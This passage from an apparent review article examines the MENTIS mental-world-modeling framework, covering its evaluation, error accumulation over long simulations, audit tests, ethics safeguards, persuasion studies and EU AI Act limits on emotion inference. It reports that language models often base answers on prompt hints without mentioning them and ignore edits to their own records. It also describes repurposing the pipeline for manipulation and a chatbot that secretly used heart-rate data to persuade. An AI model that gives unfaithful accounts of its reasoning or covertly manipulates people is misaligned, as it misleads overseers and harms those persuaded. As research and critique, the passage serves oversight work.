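That set would also teach a model what annotators imagine would happen. Recordings of real interactions would be better evidence, but a recording shows only what followed the action someone took, not what would have followed the other five. It also doesn't show mental states directly. Fei and Zhao suggest indirect sources, including people's explanations of their choices, their later behavior, and pairs of scenes that differ in a single mental state. Such pairs take a lot of work. *MindWorldBench* began with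 more than 2,000 candidates, of which experts kept 744.

The training reward also matters. *RLVR-World* trained a model on the text games with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct predictions. Compared with ordinary training on examples, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points when the action changed nothing, but by only 8.9 points when it changed something. The trained model matched GPT-4 in the first case (73.6%) and was far behind it in the second (33.1%). Most of the improvement came from learning when to leave things as they were, which an average over both cases would hide.

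The same could happen with a joint state. If a scene has 40 entries and an action changes three of them, a model that copies the present state gets 37 right without predicting any of the changes. Researchers should therefore score the changed entries separately.

Some changes also matter more than others. "Lisa moves the bag and smiles" and "Lisa moves the bag and sighs" differ by one word, but Amy may apologize only after the second. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) makes the general point that a predicted state can closely match the real one in wording and still lead an agent to a different decision. For MWM, it would make sense to reward predicted states that lead to the same next action as the true state.

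Models may still make large errors even when their training data is good. For the main robot in their study, Duan and colleagues adapted the models with 1,779 episodes of the same four tasks, in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or clumsy. The best model still scored only 60.3 for physical outcomes over whole episodes. Mental outcomes, such as whether Lisa has taken offense, are presumably harder to predict than whether a gripper has caught a piece of fruit.

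### Self-checks and uncertainty

A less demanding option is to check each simulated future before scoring it. Another prompt could check whether the physical and mental halves of the merged state agree, which would catch a state in which a woman watches a glass fall but believes it is still standing. It could also check for contradictions within the mental half. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* notes that most existing models update one kind of mental entry, such as beliefs, without adjusting the others. For example, Bob might stop believing that the gift is in the living room but still intend to search there.

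Such a check can't catch a future that is internally consistent but wrong. If the simulator predicts that Lisa doesn't mind Amy moving her bag, that Lisa stays friendly and that the chair is clear, the check finds no contradiction, even if Lisa would actually mind. Running the simulation several times probably wouldn't help much, since many of the models' mistakes on Menti-Bench seem to be systematic.

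In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) hypothesize that video world models invent things mostly in situations that their training data rarely covered. If that also holds for language models, an unusual scene would be another warning sign, and a system could respond to it with more caution. But people outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't see those companies' training data, so MENTIS would need an indirect measure of how unusual a scene is.

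Fei and Zhao also want later systems to carry uncertainty forward. MENTIS simulates only one future per option, although Lisa may agree to Amy's request or refuse it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she agrees, and the evaluator would score agreement at 0.9 and refusal at 0.4. The expected value of asking is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75. MENTIS would report either 0.9 or 0.4, depending on which future it simulated.

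Keeping several futures would also solve the mismatch problem, as long as each is a complete joint state. In one future Lisa agrees, the chair is clear and Amy is relieved, while in another Lisa refuses, the bag stays and Amy is annoyed. Averaging over whole futures keeps each person's thoughts together with the events that caused them. This takes more computation, since three futures for each of six options makes 18 simulations, and the probabilities are useful only if they are roughly right.

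### Longer horizons

The most ambitious proposal is to simulate many steps, so that a system could follow how a promise, a favor or an insult affects people later. Errors accumulate over these steps. If a simulator gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets five steps in a row right 59% of the time and ten steps 35% of the time. *World Models* (2026), another survey, reports that language models used this way become substantially less accurate as a simulation gets longer.

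The same happens with video. On the main robot, Duan and colleagues found that the overall score of Cosmos 3 fell from 54.0 for the first 30 seconds to 26.6 for the whole episode. GE-Sim 2.0 fell much less, from 73.9 to 63.3. Early performance was also a poor predictor of later performance. Cosmos 3 was the second-best model for the first minute, but IRASim had overtaken it by 70 seconds.

These models had to continue from their own predictions without seeing what really happened. An assistant working with a person can look again after each step and correct its state, so it may rarely need to simulate far ahead. But a system that has to judge the long-term effects of an action before taking it must simulate them without those corrections.

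Longer simulations also make the problem with the transition equation harder to avoid. Splitting Alice's gesture into its four events would let each depend on the one before, but it turns one prediction into four, each of which can be wrong. A single step requires fewer predictions, but the simulator then has to predict Bob's belief, his walk and Alice's reaction correctly all at once.

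## Inspecting, correcting and misusing models of people's minds

Many tasks don't require a model of anyone's mind. Fei and Zhao think MWM is worth its cost when three conditions hold together:

- The person doesn't see or know everything in the scene.
- What she believes, wants or feels changes which action is sensible or acceptable.
- The action has a social meaning as well as a physical effect.

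In one example, a household robot finds a medicine bottle in the wrong place and silently moves it. If the owner didn't see this, she may think she has lost the bottle or that someone is taking control of her medication. Whether the robot should move the bottle, ask first or leave it alone depends on what she knows and how she would feel about it. Gripping a cup, by contrast, depends on shape, weight and friction, and people's beliefs matter only when the robot has to decide whether to hand the cup to someone.

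These conditions describe when knowing a person's mental state would help, but a robot can only guess it, and acting on a guess can be worse than ignoring the person's mental state. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner saw the robot pick up the bottle. If the robot moves it silently, it loses 10 points if she didn't see and none if she did. Asking first always loses 1 point because it is a nuisance. A robot that always asks therefore loses 1 point on average, and one that always knew what she had seen would lose 0.5. But a robot that guesses correctly 80% of the time and treats its guess as fact loses 1.5. It would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do better than always asking.

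A robot that accounted for its 20% doubt would ask every time. Fei and Zhao recommend this kind of caution in care settings, where they think MWM is best used to decide when a machine should not act on its own. Their experiments don't test such decisions, because Menti-Bench is about what a fictional person does next.

### What a written record can show

Fei and Zhao argue that explicit mental states also make a system auditable. MENTIS saves every prompt, reply, parsed state, simulated future and score. If it predicts that Amy will move Lisa's bag, a researcher can check whether the parsed state is missing Lisa's rule, which would be impossible if the system returned only an answer letter.

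This makes bugs easier to find. But the record contains only what the system wrote, which may be wrong about the scene, or may be right and still have no influence on the answer. An auditor needs a different test for each failure.

Fei and Zhao define several measures of process quality for errors about the scene. To measure fidelity, a language model judge compares each predicted state, observation and future with its gold annotation. It scores physical accuracy, mental accuracy, consistency of meaning, the plausibility of the transition, and how well the physical and mental halves fit together, each from 0 to 1. Researchers are supposed to check the judge against human ratings before relying on it. The leakage rate is the share of scenes in which the observation includes a fact the target person cannot know.

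The most revealing measure is called "right answer, wrong world":

share = correct answers with a poor process / all correct answers

A process counts as poor if the judge rates its quality below a threshold, which the paper doesn't specify. The best version of MENTIS answers about 406 scenes correctly. If the judge found a poor process behind 61 of those answers, the share would be 15%.

That 15% is invented, because the paper reports only final-action scores and gives no values for any of these measures. Fei and Zhao attribute the gains partly to "faithful states, leak-free observations, plausible transitions", but their published results can't establish this. The oracle interventions show that errors in the parsed state cause MENTIS to get some answers wrong, but they don't show how many of its correct answers are based on a faulty state.

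The omission is odd because Fei and Zhao warn that a system that is right for the wrong reason can't be trusted when its inputs change, and they say researchers should report this problem separately. They also say their release includes the traces for every record, so someone else could calculate the missing figures.

### Editing a belief

Perfect scores on these measures wouldn't show that the prediction depends on the written state. Showing this requires the editing test that Fei and Zhao propose for future systems, in which a researcher changes an entry, such as a belief, and checks whether later predictions change accordingly. The researcher should also check the chosen action, since users rely on it.

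The edit has to change every part of the state that supports the old prediction. If the researcher replaces Lisa's rule with permission to move her gear, the physical half of the state may still record Lisa telling Amy to ask first, and a model that reads this could reasonably keep its old prediction. The edit must also clearly call for a different answer. Asking Lisa to move the bag is polite with or without a rule, so an unchanged answer might mean only that the model favors polite answers.

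*Position* (2026) describes a related test that changes the input instead. The researcher finds a factor that the model's written reasoning treats as decisive, changes it in the prompt, and checks whether the answer changes. This test would suit MENTIS because its evaluator writes a short explanation with each set of scores. If the explanation cites Lisa's rule, removing the rule from the story should change the score.

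Such tests are useful because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which language models often based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. It also cites work that found models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. However, the review notes that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the study used only one kind of hint.

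The experiment closest to editing a belief is in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 12 open-weight models write a structured record and then make a decision that followed from it by a fixed rule. In one task, the record was a checklist for grading a chemistry answer, and the grade was the sum of the points for each item. The researchers edited the record and asked for the decision again. If they changed an item from true to false, the grade should have changed accordingly.

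When the models' records were edited, their decisions often didn't change to match. In a fact-checking task, the models' decisions agreed with their own records about 72% of the time, but agreed both before and after the edit only 49% of the time. The average drop was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. On a task about running computer code, the largest model's score fell from 74% to 16%, probably because it could work out the result from the code without the edited record.

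In another task, writing the record raised the models' average accuracy from 41% to 49%, but they followed it both before and after an edit in only about 22% of cases. A record can therefore improve answers without determining them. Similarly, the gain from the structured state on Fei and Zhao's ladder doesn't show that the system bases its answers on the fields, because it can still read the story.

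MENTIS has a better chance of passing. Its later stages don't reread the story, so they can't easily bypass an edit. Its final choice is calculated outside the language model, and Somov and colleagues found that most of the problem disappeared when an external tool calculated the decision from the record. Stronger instructions helped only a little. However, a language model still produces the scores in MENTIS, and nobody has published a test of whether those scores respond to edits. Somov and colleagues also tested different models from those in MENTIS, and turned off reasoning mode in the models that had it.

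The models generally followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that fixed one. If MENTIS behaved the same way, a person could correct its false assumption about her and still get a decision based on that assumption.

### Risks and safeguards

The ability to correct such assumptions is one of the main safeguards in Fei and Zhao's ethics statement. A model of what someone believes and fears can be used to help or manipulate her, so the statement rules out covert profiling, surveillance of employees or students, persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities, and punishing people for their inferred mental states.

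An operator could turn MENTIS into a tool for manipulation by replacing the evaluator's three scores with one that measures how close a person's predicted belief is to the one the operator wants. This would take little work because the pipeline already simulates how each option changes what other people believe.

Mistakes can do harm without any bad intent. Fei and Zhao mention an older adult who refuses a reminder because it makes her feel she is losing her independence. A system that records her as confused might lead her family to take more decisions away from her, and the more she depends on them, the harder it is for her to object. For health, care, education and legal settings, the statement therefore calls for human oversight and forbids psychological assessment or diagnosis.

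Norms are another source of error. In some cultures, a polite guest turns down an offer of tea once or twice before accepting it. A system built on other customs might take the first refusal literally and predict that the guest doesn't want any. Fei and Zhao say that anyone who applies MWM in another culture must adjust its norms as well as translate the text.

The general safeguards are to record how uncertain each inferred mental state is, infer only what the task requires, ask when unsure, and let people see and challenge what a system has assumed about them. Using such a system with real people would also require informed consent and limits on how much data it collects and how long it keeps that data.

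MENTIS doesn't implement most of this. It records no probabilities for beliefs, and it always picks an option, so it can't decline to answer or ask a question. The evaluator's veto does nothing to prevent profiling. Fei and Zhao acknowledge that the framework doesn't enforce their safeguards and that builders remain responsible. The benchmark is licensed only for research, but a company could write similar prompts without using the benchmark.

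Mental World Modeling presents the written record as the best protection against misuse because it leaves a trail, but the trail helps only if someone independent can read it. An employer who secretly profiles his staff would also control the logs, and the staff wouldn't know to ask for them. Saving every guess about people's fears and loyalties also conflicts with the advice to keep as little data as possible, and it would make a leak more harmful.

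### Personal information and persuasion

Evidence on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive is mixed. A 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic facts about its opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports this result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. That figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information.

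*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested that effect more directly. Its chatbots received people's starting opinions and their stated reasons, and in some conditions also their age, education, party and other details. Personalization mattered less than how the developers trained and prompted the models. In two experiments on charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one experiment.

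These studies mostly used fixed facts about people. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to MWM, a chatbot that continually guesses a person's state of mind. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on everyday topics. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

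While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers revealed the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear evidence that the effect of sensing on opinions had shrunk. Telling people about such a system may therefore not be enough to protect them.

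The study is small, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain the later ratings. The chatbot was instructed to infer the person's state only when it had the data, so the effects of the instructions and the data are hard to separate. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot's guesses about emotions were correct. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, and a change in style alone might make a system more persuasive.

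### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The EU AI Act makes a small part of the ethics statement's recommendations legally binding. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also covers companies based outside the EU that put AI systems on the EU market, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

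Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, and the European Commission's guidelines apply this definition to the ban. According to Agent Scout (2026), typing patterns count but analysis of what a text says does not. An employer who ran MENTIS on videos of staff meetings to record how each person felt would probably break the law. The ban wouldn't cover running it on their chat messages, although data-protection law would still apply.

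It also covers only emotions, one of the nine entries that MWM keeps for each person, so it doesn't apply to a record of an employee's beliefs or goals. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. That ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that nudges someone's opinion about social media.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and left the emotion ban in place. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* describes the new prohibitions, concerning child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who didn't consent. The amendments also delayed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These uses include emotion recognition where it is still legal. Until those rules apply, a shop that uses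 AI to read its customers' moods from their faces doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for human oversight and record-keeping.
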